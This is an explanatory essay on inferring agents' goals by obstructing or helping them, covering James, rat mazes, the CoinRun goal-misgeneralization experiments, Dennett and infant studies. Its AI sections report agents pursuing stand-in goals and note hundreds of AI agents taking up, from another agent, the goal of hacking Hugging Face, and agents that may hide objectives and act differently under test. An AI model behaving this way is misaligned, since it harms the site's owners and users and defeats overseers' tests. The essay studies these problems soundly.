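# Inferring an AI agent's goals by helping and obstructing it

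## Why watching an agent is not enough to know its goal

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining and predicting what an agent does by naming the outcome it pursues. People do this constantly with each other and with animals, mostly without noticing. It now matters in practice for software too, because AI systems act on their own for long stretches and their safety depends a good deal on what they are trying to bring about. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb, so the same machine can serve different goals.

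Watching an agent often fails to reveal its goal, because one course of action usually suits several goals equally well. An observer can instead interfere by blocking the agent's path, giving it what it seems to want, or separating two things it might want, and then see what it does next. Developmental psychologists created scenes of this kind to study how infants attribute goals, and computer scientists expressed the inference mathematically.

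Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor that has a box at the right end. The agent walks to the box and stops. It may want the box, or it may want to be at the right end, where the box happens to be. It may also be obeying an instruction to go right, and have stopped only because the corridor ends. The walk would be the same in all three cases, so watching it repeatedly would not help us choose between them, but changing the corridor would.

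| Change to the corridor | Wants the box | Wants the right-hand end | Only goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Walks to the end | Walks to the end | Walks to the end |
| A barrier blocks the way; a side passage leads round it, but the agent must first step back to the left | Takes the side passage | Takes the side passage | Stays at the barrier |
| The box moves to the middle | Stops at the box | Walks past the box to the end | Walks past the box to the end |
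| The experimenter hands over the box at the start | Stays where it is | Walks to the end | Walks to the end |

No single change in the table distinguishes all three agents. The barrier identifies the agent that only goes right, and either moving the box or handing it over identifies the agent that wants the box, so the barrier and one of the other two changes together distinguish all three.

These predictions assume that the agent knows the side passage leads round the barrier, and that obedience means only moving right. An agent that doesn't know of a detour will stand at the barrier just as the obedient one does, however much it wants the box. An obedient agent that takes "go right" to mean "get to the right-hand end" will use the side passage. So the barrier can distinguish a fixed movement from the pursuit of an outcome, but it can't show whether someone else gave the agent that outcome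 as a goal. This is often what is in doubt with AI systems, because they act on written instructions.

The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the idea behind the barrier its classic form in 1890. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move straight ahead when nothing is in the way, so their motions look alike until something blocks them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round its edge. Romeo, blocked by a wall, climbs it or finds some other way to Juliet. He changes his path to reach the same destination, while the filings keep to theirs and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way.

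James knew that some unlikely things pass this test. Physiologists of his century dabbed acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the right foot wiped it off. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord had purposes. James reported the argument without taking a side, which seems wise. The frog does change its means when the usual means fail, but that alone does not show what is going on inside it.

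### Goals, policies and rewards

The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or that determines their results. In the corridor example, it is the walls, the floor and the box. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each state of the environment. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, to represent what the agent is optimizing.

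Write $x$ for the agent's position, $b$ for the box's position and $n$ for the right-hand end. An agent that wants the box has the reward function

$$R_{\text{box}}(x,b) = 1 \text{ if } x = b, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and an agent that wants the end has

$$R_{\text{end}}(x,b) = 1 \text{ if } x = n, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

While the box stays at the end, $b = n$, and the two functions agree in every state the agent could reach. They differ only in states where somebody has moved the box elsewhere. "Go right" is only a policy of moving right, whatever $x$ and $b$ are.

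A goal is an outcome that explains and predicts how an agent's behaviour changes when its circumstances change. "Reaching the magnet" is not a goal of iron filings, because although it predicts that they will fly towards a magnet, it also predicts that they will go around a card placed in the way, and they press against the card instead.

An intervention is a deliberate change that the experimenter makes to the agent's situation while holding the rest fixed. Obstruction makes a candidate goal harder or impossible to reach by the current route. Help makes the goal easier to reach, or achieves it without the agent. Whether a change helps or obstructs depends on the candidate goal. For example, handing over the box helps an agent that wants the box, but doesn't help one that wants to stand at the far end.

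### The same ambiguity in rats and in software

Psychologists argued for years over a real version of the corridor. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze learns where the food is, while Clark Hull's followers held that it learns a habit, such as turning right. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of the dispute, describes the design now used to tell the two apart. The maze is shaped like a plus sign. In training, the experimenter always starts the rat from the north arm and puts food in the west arm, so under either theory the rat learns to turn right at the crossing. Then the experimenter starts it from the south arm. The rat now turns left if it learned where the food was, but if it learned the habit it still turns right, away from that place.

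After a little training, most rats go to the place; after a lot, most make the turn, though this order often fails to appear in water mazes. The right description of the behaviour can therefore change with practice even though the training run looks the same throughout. Interventions can be ambiguous too. In an early version of the design, the experimenters moved the only landmark in the room, a reflective disc, and counted rats that followed it as heading for a place, but those rats might have been running at the disc itself.

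In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's policy so that it collects more reward, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so watching the agent could not show whether it was seeking the coin or the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

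That result ruled out the coin as the agent's goal but left two candidates, "get to the wall" and "keep moving right". So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it each time.

The designers rewarded this agent only for getting the coin, not for going right. It still did not learn to pursue the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. Separating the two during training helps the agent learn the intended goal for the same reason that separating them helps an observer identify the agent's goal. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level. But a few exceptions will not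 always be enough. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), when the situations that distinguish the right goal from a stand-in are rare, a policy that pursues the stand-in still earns close to the best possible average reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change.

### What a goal is for, and where it came from

The corridor agent may want the box only because there is food inside. In that case, food is an ultimate goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake, and the box is an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to the food. To test this, an observer can help the agent by giving it the food, leave the box where it is, and see whether the agent still walks to the box.

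An agent can keep pursuing a means to its reward after that means stops being useful. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

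Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. The model always fetched the key when a locked door was in the way, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. They guess that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt.

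The goal square was an assigned goal, which an agent pursues because its prompt or user gave it. An intrinsic goal shapes an agent's behaviour across contexts without being stated in the prompt. The useless key is at most weak evidence of an intrinsic goal.

Assigned goals can be dangerous. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Math for AI safety* notes that they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Blocking one route would presumably have made these agents look for others, but it would not have shown whether any of them would have attacked the site without being told to.

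### What "actually optimizing" can mean

When researchers ask what a system is optimizing, some want a description that predicts its behaviour in new situations, and others want to find a state inside the system that causes the behaviour. The definition of a goal given above is the predictive kind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the view that a thing really has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts a great deal of what it does. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to make these predictions by treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and assuming it will act to get what it wants. If the predictions succeed, then on Dennett's view no further fact is needed to establish that the thing has those beliefs and desires.

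Dennett himself raises the worry that this makes goals too easy to attribute. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. From this description we can correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already and chose its wishes to fit. We could likewise say that the corridor agent wants to do whatever it does. A goal is worth attributing to the agent if it lets us predict the detour before anyone puts up the barrier.

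Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. For a path $\tau$ through a grid, they computed its probability if an agent with some goal produced it, and its probability if a fixed rule did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible reward functions, $d$ over possible fixed rules ("devices"), and $\eta$ is the weight each one gets in advance. In one test, a policy kept going to the place where the goal square used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent, though one with the wrong goal. For a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else, the probability was 0.07. The method needs a sensible list of candidate goals with weights and becomes intractable in large environments, so it is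 more useful for clarifying the predictive view than for studying real systems.

Finding a pattern in an agent's behaviour is a separate task from finding its inner cause. Dennett insists that even if talk of desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour, it does not follow that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. That may well be true, but it is a separate empirical claim. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue similarly that an explicit inner representation might be enough for a language model to have a belief, but is not required.

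The CoinRun agent shows how far the two readings can diverge. Its training used a critic, a second component that estimates future reward and guides learning but does not choose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest right at the end wall. Someone who looked inside the system for a stored preference would have found one for the wall and predicted, wrongly all 114 times, that the agent would stop there.

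Even information that an observer can read from a network may not affect what the network does. Arghal and colleagues could recover the rough location of the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, but overwriting that activity one layer at a time, at the positions they had read, did not change the model's moves. Only broader overwriting, across all layers at once, had an effect.

Looking inside the agent is still useful because its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually assume an animal's goals, such as food, safety and mating, and infer its beliefs from its behavior. With a language model, both are uncertain. An agent that walks the wrong way may lack the goal, or may be wrong about where things are. When Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the model's picture of the grid, on average 58% of the moves that were mistakes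 on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Someone watching only the agent's behavior would have counted all of those moves as evidence against its having the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can give an objective answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or claim it for later. One can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only captures how well a formal model fits the system. Several of these distinctions suggest further interventions, such as swapping the cheese for another piece or making it inedible until tomorrow. The list of possible conditions has no natural end, which limits how precise any answer can be, but this doesn't make coarse answers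 arbitrary. For example, moving the coin settled whether the CoinRun agent was after it.

AI agents raise three harder questions. The first is whether interventions can distinguish an agent's own goal from an instruction it is following flexibly and well. The second is how far interventions can narrow the set of possible goals, since rival reward functions sometimes fit every observation equally well. The third is whether interventions still work on an agent that conceals its objective and may act differently once it recognizes a test.

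## Experiments in which infants watch an agent meet an obstacle or make a choice

Infants in their first year cannot say what goal they think an agent has, so psychologists infer it from how long the infants look at events. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes the standard procedure. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. (Some studies instead show the event a set number of times and call this familiarization.) During the repetitions, the infant comes to expect events of this kind to go a certain way. The experimenter then changes something in the scene and shows two new events, one that fits the expectation and one that breaks it.

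If infants look longer at one of these events than at the other, they can tell the two apart, and psychologists usually take the longer look as surprise. But looking time does not reveal what surprised the infant. An unfamiliar movement or a livelier animation could hold their attention as well as a strange choice of goal. So experimenters choose test events that put the goal in conflict with the familiar movement, and they run control groups that watch the same test events after a slightly different start. Looking time can also disagree with other measures. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that it disagrees with predictive gaze, meaning where infants look before an action is finished.

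### Taking away a barrier

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants could predict what an agent would do in a situation they had not seen it in before. They habituated 12-month-olds to a computer animation in which a small circle reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. Then they removed the rectangle, which counts as help because it makes the large circle easier to reach. In one test film the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight across.

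Infants looked longer at the jump. If they had learned only how the small circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them, because they had never seen it. The result is therefore evidence that they expected the circle to reach an outcome by the shortest route, rather than to repeat a habitual movement.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a control for the possibility that jumping over nothing is just more fun to watch. Other infants saw the same jump and the same two test films, but during habituation the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants did not show the same pattern. A follow-up study at 9 months found the original effect, and again did not find it in the control condition.

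The large circle never moved in these films, so an infant could take the goal to be either the circle or the spot beside it. The same ambiguity arises with the box at the end of the corridor, and removing a barrier does not resolve it.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explained the result by the principle of rational action, which many later writers call the principle of efficient action. According to this principle, an observer accepts an outcome as the goal of an action only if the action is the most sensible way to reach that outcome that the physical surroundings allow. They called this way of interpreting events the teleological stance. It connects an action, an end state and the constraints on the agent, so an observer who knows any two can work out the third.

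Csibra and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds could infer a goal they weren't shown. The infants watched a big ball follow a small one towards two barriers with a narrow gap between them. The small ball went through the gap, the big one went round, and both left the screen, so infants never saw a catch. One group then saw the same chase with a wider gap, and looked longer when the big ball still took the detour. Another group saw the part of the scene where the balls had gone. The small ball stopped there, and infants looked longer when the big ball travelled past it than when it stopped alongside.

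In a third version, infants had to infer the obstacle. They saw a ball jump, but a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants looked longer if it revealed an empty space than if it revealed an obstacle. The jump was physically possible without an obstacle, but infants seem to have expected one because jumping would otherwise have wasted effort.

Infants' own actions also fit this account. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied the movement if the adult's hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket round her shoulders. Using her forehead made sense when her hands were busy, but the infants' hands were free, so they did not need to do the same.

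The 1995 title says that infants take the intentional stance, Dennett's name for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Three years later Csibra and Gergely defended a more modest reading, in which the infant needs only to register the rectangle and the end point. The infant does not have to think that the circle wants to reach the other circle and believes the rectangle is solid. The two readings predict different behaviour only when the agent is mistaken or pretending.

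Csibra and Gergely reasoned that if attributing goals does not depend on attributing mental states, then autistic children, who often have trouble attributing mental states, should have no trouble attributing goals. By 2003 Csibra could cite studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children do. But *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews later experiments in which infants of 13 and 15 months seemed to expect agents to act on false beliefs, so the period when infants attribute goals without attributing mental states may be short.

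Csibra and Gergely point out that an observer who thinks only in terms of goals and obstacles can change what an agent does only by physical means, such as blocking its way. An observer who also thinks in terms of beliefs can change what the agent does by telling it something.

### Moving the object

To tell whether a reach is aimed at an object or at its location, an experimenter has to move the object. The psychologist Amanda Woodward did this in 1998 with a design that dozens of laboratories have since used. Infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys until they habituated. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the hand reached to a new place for the same toy, and in the other it reached to the old place and grasped the other toy.

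Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the new toy. Each test event changed either the toy or the path and kept the other the same, so infants evidently cared more about a change of toy than a change of path. Six-month-olds showed the same pattern in a further experiment, and 5-month-olds showed a weaker version. When the toy was touched by an inanimate object about the size of the actor's arm instead of by a hand, 9-month-olds no longer showed the pattern, which makes it less likely that any movement ending at a toy would have produced it.

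Csibra accepts the result but thinks it proves less than people suppose. Infants might associate a hand with the toy it usually ends up holding, without seeing that the hand reaches *in order to* get the toy. To show that they grasp this, an experiment needs an action that makes sense only as a means. Csibra finds one in a 2000 study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville. They put a toy in each of two transparent boxes, and 12-month-olds watched a hand touch one box, open it and take out the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. When the toys sat in front of the boxes throughout, so that opening a box was pointless, infants formed no particular expectation about which box the hand would touch. They treated the box as an instrumental goal only when the hand had to open it to get the toy.

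Woodward's swap also doesn't show how broadly to describe the goal. The actor might want this particular toy truck, any orange dump truck, or any truck. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) studied this question in six experiments with 12-month-olds. A similar question came up earlier about the mouse and its piece of cheese.

### Does the observer need to know what the agent prefers?

In some experiments, the hand or an animated box repeatedly approaches object A when A is the only object there. The experimenter then moves A and puts a new object, B, in its old place. Infants typically do not look longer when the agent goes to B. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (2020) confirms this for hands that grasp a lone object. The result is puzzling because repeatedly approaching the same object looks like a clear case of pursuing a goal.

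Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon, who first reported this with 5.5-month-olds, proposed that infants do attribute a goal to the agent, but that the goal gives them no basis for predicting a choice the agent has not faced. An agent that went to A when B was absent might prefer B when both are present.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found this implausible. If you see one person chasing another, you expect the chase to continue through a crowd of strangers, even though you don't know how the pursuer feels about any of them. Hernik and Southgate suspected that infants in the one-object version never attributed a goal to the agent. A straight path to the only object in view doesn't show that the agent chose it over something else or adapted its route to get there.

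The two explanations predict different results when infants get better evidence of a goal but still learn nothing about preferences. Hernik and Southgate showed 9-month-olds a red block that approached a single object by a curved path. For one group, a wall made the detour necessary. A second group saw the same path with no wall. At test, a new object stood where the old one had been, and the old one stood on the other side.

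The second group does not rule out the possibility that infants in the first group thought the block was choosing the object rather than the wall. So the experimenters added a third group, which saw the block take the same path around a wall too short to require a detour. Each group had 16 infants.

| What infants saw first | Mean looking time when the block went to the new object | Mean looking time when it went to the old object | Infants who looked longer at the new choice |
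|---|---|---|---|
| A detour that the wall made necessary | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 of 16 |
| The same path with no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 of 16 |
| The same path round a wall too short to need it | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group reliably distinguished the two choices. Those infants had no information about whether the block would prefer the new object, yet they expected it to keep pursuing the old one. This contradicts the claim that infants need such information. Hernik and Southgate still give preference a role at an earlier stage, since infants in Woodward's original version may attribute a goal because they see an agent pick one thing over another.

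The evidence is not strong. The comparisons of the first group with each of the others gave p-values of 0.038 and 0.048, and the experimenters excluded 25 infants, for reasons such as fussiness or very short looks, to reach a sample of 48. The experiment also does not show that efficiency alone is enough for infants to attribute a goal. The wall's width changed from trial to trial, and the block's path changed with it. Hernik and Southgate cite other work in which young infants attributed a goal only after seeing some variation of this kind. The control groups saw paths that varied in the same way, so variation alone was not enough, but no group saw an efficient path that stayed the same.

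### How much an agent will pay

An agent that accepts the extra effort of a detour reveals something about how much it values the destination. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants draw this conclusion. The study varied how much the agent was obstructed, so that it would accept some obstacles and refuse others.

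In the first experiment, 24 ten-month-olds watched a cartoon circle that could jump over a barrier to reach a square or a triangle. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a high one. Then the barriers disappeared and the circle chose between the square and the triangle, which were equally far away.

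Suppose that the agent goes to a target whenever the reward $R$ of getting there exceeds the cost $C$ of the action. The four decisions then put everything in order:

$$C_{\text{low}} < R_{\text{square}} < C_{\text{medium}} < R_{\text{triangle}} < C_{\text{high}}.$$

So the circle should choose the triangle. Infants looked at the test events for 28.4 seconds on average when the circle chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle.

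The circle accepted each target once and refused it once, so infants could not have relied on how often it went to each. Liu and colleagues also matched the duration of the jumps and the circle's reactions, including an interested "Mmmm!" before each jump and a neutral "Hmmm…" before each refusal. But a higher jump also covers more distance and is faster, so infants may have just linked the triangle to big movements.

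The second experiment, with another 24 infants, replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness to remove the differences in distance and speed, but the agent still climbed higher for the target it valued more. The third, with 32 infants, used trenches of different widths, so that all the jumps reached the same height. Infants first watched a ball roll off the edge of each trench and shatter. In both experiments, infants again looked longer when the agent chose the target it had done less to reach.

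Across all 80 infants, the difference was about five seconds (27.0 against 21.6). Liu and colleagues fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance. They predicted a direction only for the second and third experiments, where they used one-tailed tests, but the results would also have passed the usual threshold with two-tailed tests. No single visual feature is common to all three experiments, so the best explanation is that infants track something like effort. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants think of this as the agent's exertion or as physical force, and whether infants would weigh risk or mental effort in the same way.

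A series of increasingly large obstacles improves on the barrier and the swap, which show what an agent wants, by showing roughly how much the agent wants it. Researchers can then compare how much the agent wants two things it has never had to choose between.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent may fail to bring about an outcome because it does not want to or because it cannot. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling Versus Unable*, exposed infants to both kinds of failure. An adult handed toys to an infant across a table, and sometimes the handover failed. In some of these cases the adult was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or kept it to play with. In others the adult was unable, for example because the toy slipped and fell.

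Here the experimenters measured impatience instead of looking time. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reached more and looked away more when the adult would not hand over the toy than when the adult could not. Six-month-olds reacted much the same in both cases.

The infant ended up without a toy in either case, so disappointment at the outcome cannot explain the difference. The clumsy adult also never completed the action, so infants could not have inferred the goal from the result. The design cannot fully rule out that infants were responding to visible differences between teasing and fumbling. The experimenters used several versions of each, but an infant who has learned that certain faces and gestures mean no toy is coming could react differently without any idea of what the adult intends.

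In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues made the same comparison with chimpanzees. Without any training, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was unable to.

### Goals or surface cues?

Several psychologists have suspected that infants respond to something simpler than goals. For example, infants may treat anything that starts moving by itself as having a goal. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds are more likely to attribute goals to things that seem to move by themselves than to things that something else has launched. But infants of 9 and 12 months still attributed a goal when the experimenters removed every sign of self-motion from the jumping animation and left enough information to judge whether the route was efficient.

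Contact and attention are other candidates. A hand that keeps touching a toy draws the eye to it, so a new toy might get a longer look for that reason alone. Woodward replied in a 2009 review that infants respond differently when an action is ambiguous, or when cues suggest that the agent is inanimate, although the contact and the pull on attention may be the same. I take this to be the right kind of reply, since it

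 compares events that share the surface feature and differ in whether a goal makes sense of them.

A third suspicion is that infants of 6 and 9 months attribute goals to familiar actions, such as grasping, and to little else. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003) call this the narrow-scope view in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*. They contrast it with the teleological stance, which predicts that infants will also attribute goals to unfamiliar actions and objects, as long as the agent reaches the same end in varying ways and the action has a noticeable effect.

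The best evidence that experience plays a role comes from infants too young to reach well. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes experiments in which 3-month-olds wore mittens that stuck to toys. After some practice, these infants expected an actor to keep reaching for the same toy after the toys switched places, whereas untrained infants had no particular expectation. Watching someone else use the mittens did not help. But the paper also lists cases in which infants attributed goals to nonhuman agents or to movements that no body could make, which the infants could not have practiced.

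*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Its five experiments with 117 infants suggest that 3-month-olds can infer the goals of reaches without having reached for things themselves, but do not start by assuming that a reach is aimed at an object rather than a place. If so, their indifference after a swap is a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence.

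It is still unclear where infants' expectation of efficiency comes from. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that four-month-olds' pupil sizes show some sensitivity to efficiency, but only when the scene includes a barrier. This sensitivity could be innate, or infants could have learned it from four months of watching people act efficiently.

### Attributing goals to things that have none

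In all the animated experiments, the agent's behaviour was fixed before the infant saw it. The small circle follows the path that an animator drew, so if someone erased the rectangle and changed nothing else, the circle would still jump with nothing in its way, as it does in one of the two test films. An infant who expects the circle to go straight when the rectangle is gone has made a sensible inference from good evidence, but is wrong about that circle.

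The circle doesn't have a goal even by Dennett's generous test. Attributing a goal to it explained every jump while the rectangle was in place, but stopped predicting its path as soon as the rectangle was gone.

Adults make the same attributions. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described it as a story about characters. Torabian and Grossman describe a more recent demonstration in which arrows move at random but keep pointing at a target, and viewers see a pack of wolves hunting a sheep. The arrows' paths don't bring them closer to the target, so the impression of a goal comes entirely from the way they point.

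Infants may not be making quite this mistake about the shapes. In *For 19-Month-Olds, What Happens On-Screen Stays On-Screen*, Revencu and Csibra note that psychologists know little about how infants interpret animations. Their experiments suggest that 19-month-olds keep on-screen events separate from the room around them. Perhaps younger infants, too, take the circle as a picture of an agent, much as adults do with a cartoon. Their expectations would then be about a character in a story, and would still not be evidence that the shape on the screen has a goal.

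Live actors raise a different problem, because they do have goals. The person whose hand appeared in Woodward's experiment reached for one toy in some test events and the other toy in the rest because their assigned goal was to follow the procedure. Infants could not infer that goal from the reaches, since a reach for either toy was equally consistent with it.

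## Experiments with helpers and hinderers

Most of the agents described so far encountered walls, ramps and gaps. In other experiments, a second character helps or obstructs the agent, and infants then choose between the characters they have watched. An infant can hardly see one character as helping another without some idea of what the other is trying to do, so these choices might also show that infants attribute goals.

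### The hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known of these experiments in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a climber, a wooden shape with eyes, try and fail to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber up, and other times a hinderer pushed it down. Once the infants lost interest, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer and recorded which one each infant reached for. Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all twelve 6-month-olds.

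Unlike a longer look, which psychologists usually take as surprise, a reach presumably shows which character an infant likes.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom used a control condition to test whether infants simply like things that push upwards. The two characters made the same movements but pushed an inanimate object, which had no goal to help or hinder, and infants showed no preference between them. The researchers also paired each character with a neutral one. Infants chose the helper over the neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, which suggests that they liked the helper and disliked the hinderer.

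*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation, that infants associated the helper with a lively event. In the original films, the climber bounced when it reached the top, which happened with the helper but not the hinderer. When the climber bounced after the hinderer's push instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new versions that tested the bouncing against the direction of the climber's gaze. Infants preferred the helper even without any bouncing, as long as the climber looked towards the top of the hill. On this account, infants see an upward push as help only if there is some sign that the climber wants to be at the top.

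### The replication

Attempts to repeat the hill study had mixed results, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran it together, using a shared procedure and a preregistered plan. They reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and kept the data from 567. Among infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the characters push an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

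With a few hundred infants in a condition, chance can easily move the result by five or six percentage points. The laboratories could therefore have missed a slight preference for helpers, but not one as strong as in 2007, when 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. They concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later in development, or does not exist. They excluded 44% of the infants they tested, but it's hard to see how this could have hidden an effect as large as the one in 2007.

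The result casts doubt on the claim that infants in their first year prefer helpers to hinderers, at least in this scene. It is much weaker evidence about whether they attribute goals, because an infant would choose at random either if they had no idea what the climber was doing or if they understood that it wanted to reach the top but had no feelings about the characters that pushed it. The experiments with the jumping circle and the swapped toys avoid this ambiguity because they measure what infants expect an agent to do next. Infants can have such expectations without liking anyone, so the failed replication doesn't weaken the evidence from those experiments.

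### The same act can help or not

A push up a hill looks different from a push down it, so the hill scene always allows explanations that do not involve goals. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) removed this difference in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* by having both characters perform the same action.

Ninety 10-month-olds watched a toy lion go through one of two openings in a wall and grasp a toy. For some infants, a duck was at one opening and a flower at the other, and the lion chose the same toy four times, even though the toys changed places. Then doors blocked both openings, and the lion jumped up and down behind the wall without getting over it. Two toy elephants took turns lifting a door. One always lifted the door in front of the toy the lion had grasped, and the other always lifted the other door. Finally, the infants chose between the elephants.

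Whether lifting the duck's door helps a lion depends on the lion's goal, not on the movement itself. It helps a lion that wants the duck, but not one that wants only the flower.

When people call someone a helper, they usually mean something more, namely that the person is trying to help. Hamlin and colleagues define a helpful agent as one whose own goal is that the other agent reach its goal, whatever that is. A helpful elephant would lift the duck's door for one lion and the flower's door for another. To do so on purpose, it would have to know which toy the lion preferred. (The experimenters also expressed this definition as a mathematical model, of the kind that the next section explains.)

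The experimenters therefore varied two things. In one condition the elephants were absent while the lion made its choices, so they could not know what it preferred. In another they were present, but the lion had only one toy to grasp, so its reaches did not show a preference. Different ways of judging the elephants predict different choices, and the last row of the table gives the choices that infants made:

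| What infants might favour | Lion chose between two toys, elephants watched | Lion chose between two toys, elephants absent | Lion grasped the only toy, elephants watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any elephant that gives access to the toy grasped before | Prefer that elephant | Prefer that elephant | Prefer that elephant |
| An elephant that gives the lion what it prefers, knowingly or not | Prefer that elephant | Prefer that elephant | No preference |
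| An elephant that means to give the lion what it prefers | Prefer that elephant | No preference | No preference |
| **Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the toy grasped before** | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The results fit the third account best, but how strongly they favour it over the second depends on how precise the accounts' predictions are assumed to be. If each account predicts a preference of a particular size, the data are 187 times as likely under the third as under the second. If the accounts predict only that more than half of infants will choose a certain elephant, the ratio falls to 5.8, which is modest support.

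The result of the last condition also has another possible explanation. Hernik and Southgate suspected that infants attribute no goal to an agent that goes straight to a lone object. If they were right, these infants chose at random because they saw no goal, and their choices are not evidence about preferences.

The 37 laboratories did not test the door scene, so they did not refute this result. But the result comes from 30 infants per condition and relies on the same kind of reach as the hill study, where a strong preference in a small sample disappeared in a large one. The point about the meaning of help would hold even if the infants had all chosen at random.

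### Helping with the means or with the end

Someone struggling to open a box usually wants what is inside. Opening the box is then an instrumental goal, and getting the contents is the ultimate goal. A helper can help with one goal without helping with the other.

A later series of experiments separated the two. A puppet bear tried and failed to open one of two boxes. Two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid, and each time the bear grasped the toy inside. Then a pair of hands swapped the toys between the boxes. One rabbit opened the same box as before, which now held the other toy, and the other rabbit opened the box that now held the toy the bear had grasped. The bear did not react to either rabbit, so infants could not pick the one that seemed to please it.

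Of 24 fifteen-month-olds, 21 reached for the rabbit that gave access to the toy. Of 24 eight-month-olds, 20 reached for the rabbit that opened the old box. The younger infants may have thought that the bear wanted the box open, but they may also have liked the rabbit that did what the bear had done.

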